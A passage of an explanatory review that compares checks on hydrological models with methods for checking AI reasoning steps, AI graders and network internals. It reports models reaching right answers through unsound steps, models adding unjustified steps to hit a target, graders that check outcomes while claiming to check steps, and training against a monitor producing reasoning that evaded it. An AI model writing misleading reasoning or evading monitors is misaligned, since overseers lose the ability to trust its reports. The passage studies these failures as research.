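The median correlations with ERA5-Land were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 for the three upper soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest. For snow, the median was 0.84 across the 33 catchments that get enough of it. This corresponds to about 71% of the variance, not the 84% the paper states. The snow probe failed when Lees and colleagues fitted it to all 669 catchments, even though the network was the same, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

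They also ran two controls. When they paired each cell state with the soil moisture of a different catchment, the correlation for the second layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they shifted the data by 180 days, it fell to 0.26. These drops show that the network's memory holds information specific to the place and date. But 0.76 is still high, presumably because British catchments share much of their weather, and it is the sensible baseline for judging the 0.90. The median correlation with satellite estimates was only 0.64, though the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a correlation of just 0.50 with each other.

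Lees and colleagues conclude that the network gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that soil moisture can be read from the network's memory. The probe does not establish that the network uses this information to calculate flow, and neither control tests how well a formula based on recent rainfall would have done. The result still contrasts strikingly with the hybrids, whose labelled stores the network could bypass, because here something like a soil store formed without anyone specifying one. The probe's score of 0.90 exceeded the SHM hybrid's 0.86 over the same test period, although the probe had trained on ERA5-Land and the hybrid had not.

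### Checks on variables outside the training data

Supporters of differentiable models expect the models' named stores and fluxes to be useful in their own right. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, argue that such models can recover snowmelt, groundwater recharge and evaporation without training on them. Their global model simulates flow well in 61 large rivers that they left out of its training, and they use it to report that groundwater's share of river flow has shifted in many regions. But they mainly check the model against river flow, and the flux maps of Australian catchments included models with nearly the same flow score and completely different groundwater shares.

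Direct checks on other variables have given partial support. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) describes a model that reproduced the seasonal build-up and melting of snow in an independent data set. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), the stores of a mass-conserving network followed satellite-based soil moisture closely over time, but the wettest areas were in different places, which the paper suggests may be partly due to errors in the satellite product. Most checks of this kind cannot be run on a model that outputs only flow. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of 37 physics tests, could not score a flood-forecasting LSTM on 26 of them, in nearly every case because the model reports no evaporation, storage or heat flux. The LSTM passed five of the remaining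 tests and failed six, but these tests used artificial weather and the attributes of an average catchment.

Another common check is to train several copies of a model from different random starting weights and see whether they agree. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) found that such agreement can be very misleading. Their hybrid model trains on total evaporation but not on how much of it passes through plants. Across ten ordinary copies, the plants' share had a spread of only 0.03. They then trained ten copies with an extra term that pushed each copy's plant evaporation away from its nearest neighbours' values, and removed from each training step the part of the push that would have changed the fit. The spread rose to 0.49, and every copy still fitted the test data better than the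 worst ordinary copy.

Random starts had covered only a small part of what the data allow. Gikalo and colleagues tested one model and one quantity, but they regard 0.49 as a lower bound on the ambiguity.

### Comparing a network with sensors in the soil

When a hidden quantity has been measured, researchers can test separately whether a network contains it, whether the variable labelled as that quantity holds it, and whether it responds correctly when the inputs change. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, using soil sensors at 28 stations in the southern Great Plains of the United States. Their model, LandWM, divides the region into 9 km cells. The water stores in each cell are updated by a water balance in which a neural network determines how the water divides. Physical equations then convert the stored soil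 water into the signals that satellites should receive. LandWM is trained to predict those signals and is given no soil moisture values.

LandWM's surface store had a median correlation of 0.82 with the sensors. A regression on past rainfall, fitted to each station, reached 0.79, so the correlation alone is again unimpressive. Li and colleagues therefore looked at 36 storms that a station's gauge recorded but the model's rainfall data missed. LandWM came closer than the regression to the change the sensor measured in 26 to 28 of these storms, depending on the training run. Rainfall history cannot explain that, so LandWM must have picked up the wetting from the satellite data.

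They then replaced the physical satellite equations with neural networks. The new version predicted the satellite signals just as well, but its surface store had a correlation of only 0.32 with the sensors. A probe trained on the sensor data could still read soil moisture from the model's internal numbers with a correlation of 0.81. The variable labelled soil water no longer held this information, and nobody could have found it without sensor data to train a probe.

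For the last test, Li and colleagues added an artificial storm of 20–50 mm to the input. They compared the resulting rise in soil moisture, expressed as a fraction of soil volume, with the rise that sensors recorded after natural storms of that size. They also tried two other ways of updating the stores.

| How the stores change | Correlation with sensors | Rise after a storm on one cell | Rise after the same storm everywhere |
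|---|---|---|---|
| Water balance, infiltration also depends on neighbouring cells | 0.82 | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| Water balance, infiltration depends on the cell alone | 0.82 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| General-purpose recurrent network | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Sensors, after natural storms | – | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Soil gets wet mainly from the rain that falls on it, so a correct model should give similar figures in the last two columns, both close to 0.108. The standard LandWM, in the first row, responds about correctly to rain on one cell but far too weakly to a regional storm. The recurrent network has the opposite fault. The version that ignores neighbouring cells responds similarly in both cases, but only half as strongly as real soil. The correlations hardly differ, partly because correlation doesn't measure the size of a response and partly because satellite data keep correcting the stored water.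 Natural storms also wet neighbouring cells together, so even a long sensor record gives little evidence of which cell's rain a model is responding to. Li and colleagues could separate the effects of local and neighbouring rain only by altering the rainfall input.

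## Checking each written step of an AI system's answer

A language model asked how far a train travels in 1.5 hours at 60 km/h might write that 1.5 hours is 100 minutes, that 60 km/h is 0.9 km a minute, and that the train travels 90 km. The answer is right, but the correct conversions are 90 minutes and 1 km a minute. Correcting only the time gives 90 × 0.9 = 81 km, correcting only the speed gives 100 × 1 = 100 km, and correcting both gives 90 × 1 = 90 km again.

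An outcome check would pass this solution. Checking the intermediate steps in a catchment requires installing instruments, but the model wrote its steps down, so anyone can check them.

### Five ways to reach a right answer

A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer without a second error cancelling the first. The table gives five solutions to the train problem, all with the same wrong conversion. The last column shows the result of changing 100 minutes to 90 and redoing every step that depends on it.

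| How the answer comes out right | Solution | After correcting the time |
|---|---|---|
| True cancellation | 100 minutes at 0.9 km a minute is 90 km | 81 km |
| Guess or shortcut | 100 minutes, so probably about 90 km | 90 km, since nothing was calculated |
| Unused faulty step | 100 minutes; in any case, 1.5 × 60 = 90 km | 90 km |
| Error later repaired | 100 minutes, so 100 km; no, 1.5 hours is 90 minutes, so 90 km | 90 km |
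| Written steps that do not reflect the computation | 100 minutes at 0.9 km a minute is 90 km, but the network got 90 some other way | 81 km on paper, though the model may still answer 90 |

The text for true cancellation is identical to the text in the last row, so nobody can tell these two apart by reading.

Exact cancellation should be rare if the two errors are independent. A final answer usually has to be exactly right, whereas a catchment model passes if its flow is close to the gauge reading. Once the AI system has mistakenly written 100 minutes, 0.9 km a minute is the only speed that still gives the correct answer. Cancellation is much more likely when few answers are possible. Two sign errors in a product always cancel, and so do two mistaken reversals in a yes-or-no question.

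The slips may also not be independent, because a model can choose a step to fit an answer it already has. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes models asked to imitate a student who reached a particular wrong answer. They often solved the problem correctly, then added an unjustified step to reach the target. One derived 18, then revised the computation to produce 36, while another found 10 and subtracted something to reach 4. A model that remembers the right answer to a problem could work backwards from it in the same way.

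### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems, mostly from olympiads, that had a definite final answer. Developers had trained both models with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound, so about half of the right answers (59 of 117) had unsound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, all with unsound arguments.

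Those figures don't measure how often errors cancel out. The annotators labeled each flawed solution with its main type of error. Logical fallacies accounted for 59.8% and guesses, such as assuming that a pattern in small cases continues, for 34.1%. The remaining 6% were circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and calculation errors. A guess or a gap in a proof leaves the answer unsupported, but it doesn't introduce a mistake that a second error must reverse to make the answer correct.

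Two later studies found lower rates. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult physics questions. They counted only false claims as errors, so an unproved but plausible step passed. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic checker on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a training set whose makers had verified only the final answers. They ran the checker eight times on each solution and flagged the solution if at least six runs reported an error. Experts confirmed the errors in 88% of a sample of 50 flagged solutions.

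| Study | What counts as a flaw | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any step that does not follow, including gaps and guesses | 50% of 117 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | A false claim | 16% of 154 |
| Wu and colleagues | An error that an automatic checker reports repeatedly | at least 7% of 674,000 |

The rates differ partly because they use different definitions, and they also come from different problems and models, so the table is weak evidence about whether newer models reason more soundly. The middle figure is also less reliable than it looks, because two independent reviews, one by physicists and one by AI models, agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of cases. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a right answer and a false step.

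Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, come closest to separating the five cases. They used language models to split 1,260 pieces of written reasoning into steps and link each step to the earlier ones it drew on. This let them check whether the final answer depended on a wrong step. In the three reasoning models they studied, 79.6% of wrong steps were not used to reach the final answer, 14.4% were used to reach a wrong answer, and 6.0% were used to reach a right one.

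That 6.0% includes any true cancellations, along with errors too slight to matter and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It is an upper limit on cancellations only if the links are right, because a missed link can make a wrong step look unused. Compared with links drawn by people, the automatic links had an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false links lower the score.

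Repairs were also common. On average, the models stopped mid-reasoning to check a step 19 times per solution. When they explicitly replaced a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. A checker that rejects every solution containing a false sentence would therefore reject many that are fine. *InT* (2026) avoids this by counting an error as critical only if no later step corrects or disputes it.

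Most of these studies did not collect the labels needed to count true cancellations. A cancellation involves at least two false steps, but Yeadon and colleagues and Wu and colleagues recorded only the first. An annotator would have to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are right. In the train example, the annotator would mark both conversions wrong and the multiplication correct, and could then test whether the two errors cancel by correcting one at a time.

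### How well AI checkers find wrong steps

Expert annotation is slow. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that the leading models of the time wrote for recent olympiad problems. They then asked 29 AI checkers to grade the same steps.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
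| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% |

Weak checkers fail by approving nearly everything. More thinking time per check helped, but taking a majority vote over many quick checks did not. If a solution contains two cancelling errors and GPT-5's chances of catching each are independent, it would find at least one 95% of the time but both only 62% of the time. A checker can reject the solution after finding one error, but it must find both to recognise that they cancel.

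Most of these problems asked for a proof, so the checkers usually had no final answer to compare against. When there is one, it can largely determine their judgment. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight checkers the physics solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Among solutions with a wrong final answer, the share that the checkers caught rose by 30 percentage points when they had the correct answer. Among solutions with a right final answer but a false step, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance.

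To find out why, they gave seven of the checkers wrong answers labeled as correct. When a solution ended in the same wrong answer the checkers had been given, they flagged it 66 points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. When a sound solution was paired with a false answer, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the checker marked a correct step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. Such a checker largely checks the outcome, but reports the result as a judgment about steps.

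*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) shows one way this happens. A grading model solved the problem itself, confirmed that the student's answer matched, and passed a solution whose steps were in scrambled order. A grader using that procedure would also pass the train solution.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested a published score that counts a right answer only if an AI judge also approves the reasoning. They took 720 correctly answered mathematics solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, without changing the final answer. Three judges approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. The rest of the solution may not have used some of the altered numbers, so some of these approvals may not have been serious mistakes. But a judge that was checking the steps should have rejected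 at least some of the solutions because of the changed number.

Smaller 2026 results suggest that making a checker go step by step helps it catch errors but can also leave valid proofs unverified. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary check of whole proofs caught 8 of 10 invalid ones. A procedure that treats each step as unproven until it finds support caught all 10, but it also failed to verify 3 of the valid proofs among the 21 tested. Guo and colleagues found that checking step by step raised one model's F1 score for spotting flawed solutions from 76% to 83%, but just giving the model a list of error types to look for had almost the same effect.

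Checkers can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored checkers on whether they rejected flawed proofs and, separately, on whether they found the flaw that experts had found. Scores for rejection alone were substantially higher, because some checkers rejected a flawed proof but misidentified its flaw.

### Checks that cannot depend on the answer

Ordinary software can check some steps without access to the correct final answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a system that extracts each equation as a language model writes it and uses an algebra program to compare the two sides numerically, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If the sides differ, the system interrupts the model, points out the mismatch and lets it continue. With the best of three models, this raised the share of correct answers from 62.4%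 to 68.0%.

The program tests each equation separately, so it can catch two errors even when they cancel out. It would catch the error in "1.5 × 60 = 100" but not in "1.5 hours is 100 minutes", because the second isn't written as an equation. It also passes a correct calculation that starts from a false premise. It found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

A proof assistant closes these gaps by requiring the whole argument to be written in a formal language. The best known is Lean, in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe its central idea as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. Each step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results that the kernel has already accepted. If any step fails, Lean rejects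 the proof, even if the theorem is true and a later error would have cancelled the first. A proof that Lean accepts therefore cannot contain hidden errors that cancel out. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that anyone who distrusts the kernel can export the proof and check it with another program.

De Moura gives an example of how checking each step differs from checking outcomes. An AI system with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. The system then proved the code correct for every possible input.

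"Correct" here means that the code meets a formal specification, but that specification may not match what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the train problem by defining the time as 100 minutes and the speed as 0.9 km a minute. Lean will accept a valid proof that the distance is 90 km, because the two errors are now in the definitions, where they still cancel. Lean's conventions can cause subtler problems. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem that uses it carelessly may not mean what it appears to mean.

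A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean therefore reduces the need for repeated manual checking, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, and mathematicians who have never met can build on each other's proofs. But most questions people ask AI systems have no formal statement, and for those the written steps are the only argument.

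### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

If training on final answers allows unsound steps, one remedy is to reward sound steps. Uesato and colleagues, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), and Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), trained models to assess intermediate steps, a method known as process supervision. Yeadon and colleagues credit this research with showing that step labels are a stronger training signal than outcome labels.

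The gains have been harder to get when developers use such a model to reward another model during training. Pandit and colleagues report only limited improvement over rewarding outcomes, and blame what the step scores measure. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often score a step by letting a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. Suppose a model that has written "1.5 hours is 100 minutes" reaches 90 km in seven continuations out of ten, sometimes by correcting the error and sometimes by cancelling it with a speed of 0.9 km a minute. The false step then scores 0.7. This method rewards steps that the model can recover from, so it can favour exactly the errors that the model has learned to compensate for.

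Using a step check in training also weakens it as a test, just as a dry decade no longer tests a hydrological model that has been calibrated to it. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. A developer who rewards steps therefore needs another check, not used in training, to learn whether the steps really improved.

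### Changing one step and letting the model continue

Researchers can intervene on written reasoning much as hydrologists correct one part of a catchment model. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the procedure had four steps:

1. A model writes the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution.
2. A second model plants an error in them, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division.
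3. The first model continues from the altered text as if it had written all of it.
4. A grader compares the final answer with the correct one.

On a set of primary-school word problems, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Model | No error planted | Error in the model's own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
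| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Some recoveries were explicit corrections in the text. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text gave 1.5. Llama calculated the pay at the wrong rate, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated.

In other recoveries, the model didn't mention the error. It may have corrected the error silently, or it may never have used the altered step. A high recovery rate can therefore mean that a model is good at catching mistakes or that its written steps have little effect on its answers. Failures are easier to interpret. When Llama's accuracy drops from 96% to 43% after one change to the text, the text must have influenced many of its answers.

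Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural ones. The result may also depend on where the solution states its answer. Taşaltı and colleagues cite 2026 work by Garcia showing that, in experiments of this type, the effect follows that location rather than the place where the calculation happens. *RFEval* (2026) guards against this by planting a flawed argument that must stop before the final computation.

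A model's ability to recover from errors in a solution also depends on its training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked small models to finish partly corrupted solutions to 1,545 problems. Training on correct final answers had made the models only marginally better at this task. Models trained solely to judge whether their own answers were right did significantly better.

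None of this detects cancellation, because it starts from a sound solution and plants an error. A researcher looking for cancellation has to start from a solution with a right answer and a wrong step, correct the step, and see whether the answer changes. The hydrological version of this test keeps every other parameter fixed, but a language model rewrites everything after the corrected step. Given "1.5 hours is 90 minutes", it may now write 1 km a minute and answer 90, so the test would miss the two cancelling errors in the original solution.

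The researcher can deal with this by running the test in two ways. In one, the researcher keeps the model's other conversion and redoes only the multiplication. This gives 81 km, which proves that the errors cancelled in that solution. In the other, the researcher lets the model continue freely many times to see whether it tends to make the second error. If it writes 0.9 km a minute in most of the continuations, the error is systematic and will make other answers wrong. If it almost never does, the cancellation was a coincidence and helps little in predicting what the model will do next.

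### Whether the written steps are the real ones

All these tests treat the written steps as the model's intermediate states. But a sentence about minutes may not correspond to any quantity the network used to produce its answer, just as a soil sensor does not measure a model's soil store. Hydrologists would call this a commensurability problem. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Yeadon and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, by Lanham and colleagues and by Turpin and colleagues, as evidence that written reasoning is not always faithful.

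Unlike soil sensors, which only observe the soil, the written steps are part of the process that produces the answer, because a language model uses its own earlier text as input when it writes each new word. Changing the steps can therefore change the answer, but they may still give an incomplete or misleading account of how the model reached it.

Lee and colleagues compared the links between steps in the text of QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems with the steps' measured influence on one another. They had already linked each step to the earlier steps it appears to draw on. They then used a published method that hides one step from the network and measures how much the network's predictions for a later step change. The measured influences matched the links in the text little better than a rule that connects each step to its nearest predecessors.

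Either the text misdescribes which steps depend on which, or the measurement is poor. A poor measurement is quite possible, because a network can often recover a hidden step from a later sentence that repeats it. Lee and colleagues also mention evidence that distance alone adds noise to such measurements.

Passages in which a model appears to verify its work can also be empty. Chen and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, say that most of them have little effect on the final answer. Written reasoning can still be informative without being an exact record. Lee and colleagues found that when a model commented favourably on one of its steps, the step was correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% when the model expressed uncertainty and 46% when its comment was negative.

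How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from the steps. A mathematician who needs a valid proof can ignore how the network found it, because a proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the model worked backwards from the conclusion. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will convert hours correctly next time needs to know how it got its answer. If the network calculated 90 km from 1.5 × 60 and filled in the conversions afterwards, the wrong conversions may do no harm on the next problem, but a network that relied on them will get other distances wrong. Both solutions have the same text, so the engineer has to look for the difference in the network's internal activations.

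## Measuring and altering the internal activations of AI systems

The activations of a neural network are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A researcher who has the network's weights can record every activation exactly, overwrite any of them and rerun the rest of the network. But the activations have no labels, so the researcher first has to find out whether any of them represents a particular quantity, such as a duration of 90 minutes.

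### Copying a value from one run into another

A probe can suggest where a quantity is stored, but as with the hydrological networks, it doesn't establish that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene. The most common method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the network on one input and note the answer.
2. Run it on a second input and record the activation under study.
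3. Run the first input again, overwrite that activation with the recorded value, and let everything that depends on it recompute.
4. Compare the new answer with the one that the proposed mechanism predicts.

Suppose the first input is the train problem, 1.5 hours at 60 km/h, and the second is 2 hours at 30 km/h. The answers are 90 km and 60 km. After the copy, the answer depends on what the activation holds:

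| Content of the copied activation | Answer after the copy |
|---|---|
| Travel time | 2 × 60 = 120 km |
| Speed | 1.5 × 30 = 45 km |
| Distance | 60 km |
| Something the network does not use | 90 km |

The two inputs have to differ in both time and speed. If the second input were 2 hours at 60 km/h, an activation that held the time and one that held the distance would both give 120 km. A probe might read the travel time equally well from activations in the first and last rows.

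Patching could also help with the solution that converted 1.5 hours to 100 minutes and 60 km/h to 0.9 km a minute. The researcher would run the model on a problem that gives the time as 90 minutes, then copy the activation for the time from that run into the original one. If the answer falls from 90 to 81 km, the network was using the wrong time and a second error was cancelling it. If the answer stays at 90 km, the result is harder to interpret, because later parts of the network may have compensated for the change.

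### Good routes from an incoherent street map

An experiment with a known intermediate state shows that a good probe score can be very misleading. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on journeys through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each journey consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learned only to predict the next item. A correct model would keep track of the current intersection and the destination.

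There were three kinds of training journey: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

| Training journeys | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Two routes to one place treated alike | Valid journeys, no detours | Valid journeys, detours at 10% of turns |
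|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Altered street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The fourth column measures coherence. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, both can make the same onward journeys. The networks often accepted an onward journey after one route and rejected it after the other. For the last column, the researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination.

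Nearly every predicted turn was legal, but that is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two positions may differ only in which long sequences of moves are legal, and a test of one move at a time misses that difference.

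The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's journeys. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct journeys at the rate the network made them, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

The random-walk network still handled detours well, and 97% of its journeys remained valid when half the turns were random. It was poor at recognising that two routes led to the same place but almost perfect at telling different places apart. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always cause failures, at least on the detours tested. The experiment also doesn't establish that errors cancelled, because a false street may go unused on ordinary journeys.

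### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, it explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² above 0.9999).

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that described its predictions. The correct formula is Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended on a single mass, through the cosine of a cosine. As a control, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities,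 and the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The five formulas are probably not the best evidence, because the control's predictions were accurate and so don't show how the formula search behaves on inaccurate ones. The search might return five different formulas for five samples of much the same mistakes. Another part of the experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small data sets, each based on a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

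The network therefore didn't rely on Newtonian quantities when it learned a new task. This doesn't show that its orbit predictions contained wrong forces, because it may have predicted orbits without any law of force, as Kepler did using ellipses. The researcher may be looking for a quantity that the model doesn't contain, as with a soil sensor and a model's soil store.

The same paper explains why a probe could not have settled the matter. If several descriptions of the state can be read from the same activations, probing cannot show which one the network uses. Networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello were trained further to output the whole board. They often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting moves had taught them only what they needed to know about the board to determine the next moves, just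 as the flow record in the catchment example determined only the sum of evaporation and leakage.

In a small test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) also made mostly poor force predictions. The researchers showed them an orbit with the force at 10 of its 450 points, but didn't tell them that the numbers were forces.

Other networks do appear to track the right state. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a network that solves a puzzle in which digits must not repeat within a column. One of its components handles three neighbouring columns. In each of them, it lowers a digit's score throughout the column if the digit is already present and raises it if the digit is absent. The difference averages 1.4 points on the scale the network uses to rank its options. Much of this component's useful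 work is therefore lowering scores.

### Components that oppose the right answer

A component that lowers scores can look like an error if a researcher studies only one task. The best-known case involves GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

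Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. To test each attention head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made when the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the head had been supplying "Mary", the logit difference should fall.

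When Wang and colleagues altered the output of individual attention heads, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply for three heads, which copy that name to the output. It rose for two others, so these heads had been reducing that preference. The researchers speculated that the two heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later examined one of the two opposing heads on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. When they do, the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which helps the model predict "war". This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect and improves the model's predictions overall. The head looks like a fault only in tasks where the right answer repeats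 an earlier word.

Opposition of this kind is normal. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual components to the predicted word in 18 models. For every unit of net support, there were typically about eight units in favour of the word and seven against it. A single prediction seems to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components if a researcher ignores the signs of the contributions, but on only dozens when they are measured against the net total. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to the routine work of carrying information from layer to layer, which happens regardless of the next word.

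Two quantities that offset each other are compensating errors only if both differ from their true values. In a catchment model, for example, evaporation offsets rainfall even when both are modeled correctly. Cancellation between attention heads is therefore not enough to show an error, and for most heads nobody knows what a true value would be.

### When other parts respond to a removal

Researchers often estimate a component's importance by removing it, a technique called ablation. They replace its output with zero, an average, or its output for another input. The estimate can be badly wrong if the rest of the network adjusts to the removal.

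*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's effect in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers remove the layer and let later layers run on the changed input. The total effect was usually smaller, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of an input. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a contribution of 1 logit lowered the predicted word's logit by only about 0.3.

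McGrath and colleagues identified two reasons why disabling a component may barely change a model's output. Sometimes a later attention layer supplied more of the answer than before. In other cases, later layers that normally reduce the score of the leading word reduced it less, because the score was already lower. A small effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

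*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small lowers the difference between the two names' scores by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Eight backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had already identified, compensate for the loss. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

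An outcome check can miss both compensating errors and backup, but a researcher can tell the two apart in simple cases. The table compares the original catchment example with an imaginary network in which a main head contributes 3 logits and a backup can replace it completely.

| Parts changed | Effect on river flow of correcting the errors | Effect on the network's score of removing the heads |
|---|---|---|
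| First part only | −150 mm (evaporation) | 0 (main head) |
| Second part only | +150 mm (leakage) | 0 (backup head) |
| Both | 0 | −3 logits |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect in the catchment but not in the network. Changing one part at a time reveals the catchment's compensating errors but misses the network's backup. Real networks are rarely this simple, since two errors can also interact.

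To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate head, both with the main heads in place and without them, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are gone. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. However, the researcher must already know the main heads, and GPT-2 small is one of the few models where earlier work had identified both the main heads and their backups.

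Compensation also depends on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed similar contributions from six models trained on the same text, then repeated the removal while holding selected opposing and backup heads at their original outputs.

| Model size, parameters | Contribution removed, logits | Fall in score, other heads respond | Fall in score, selected heads held fixed |
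|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Removing attention heads slightly raised the small model's score, and holding the other heads fixed revealed nearly all the damage. Compensation masked much less of the damage in the larger model. One reason is that opposing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the model recovers less when they subtract less.

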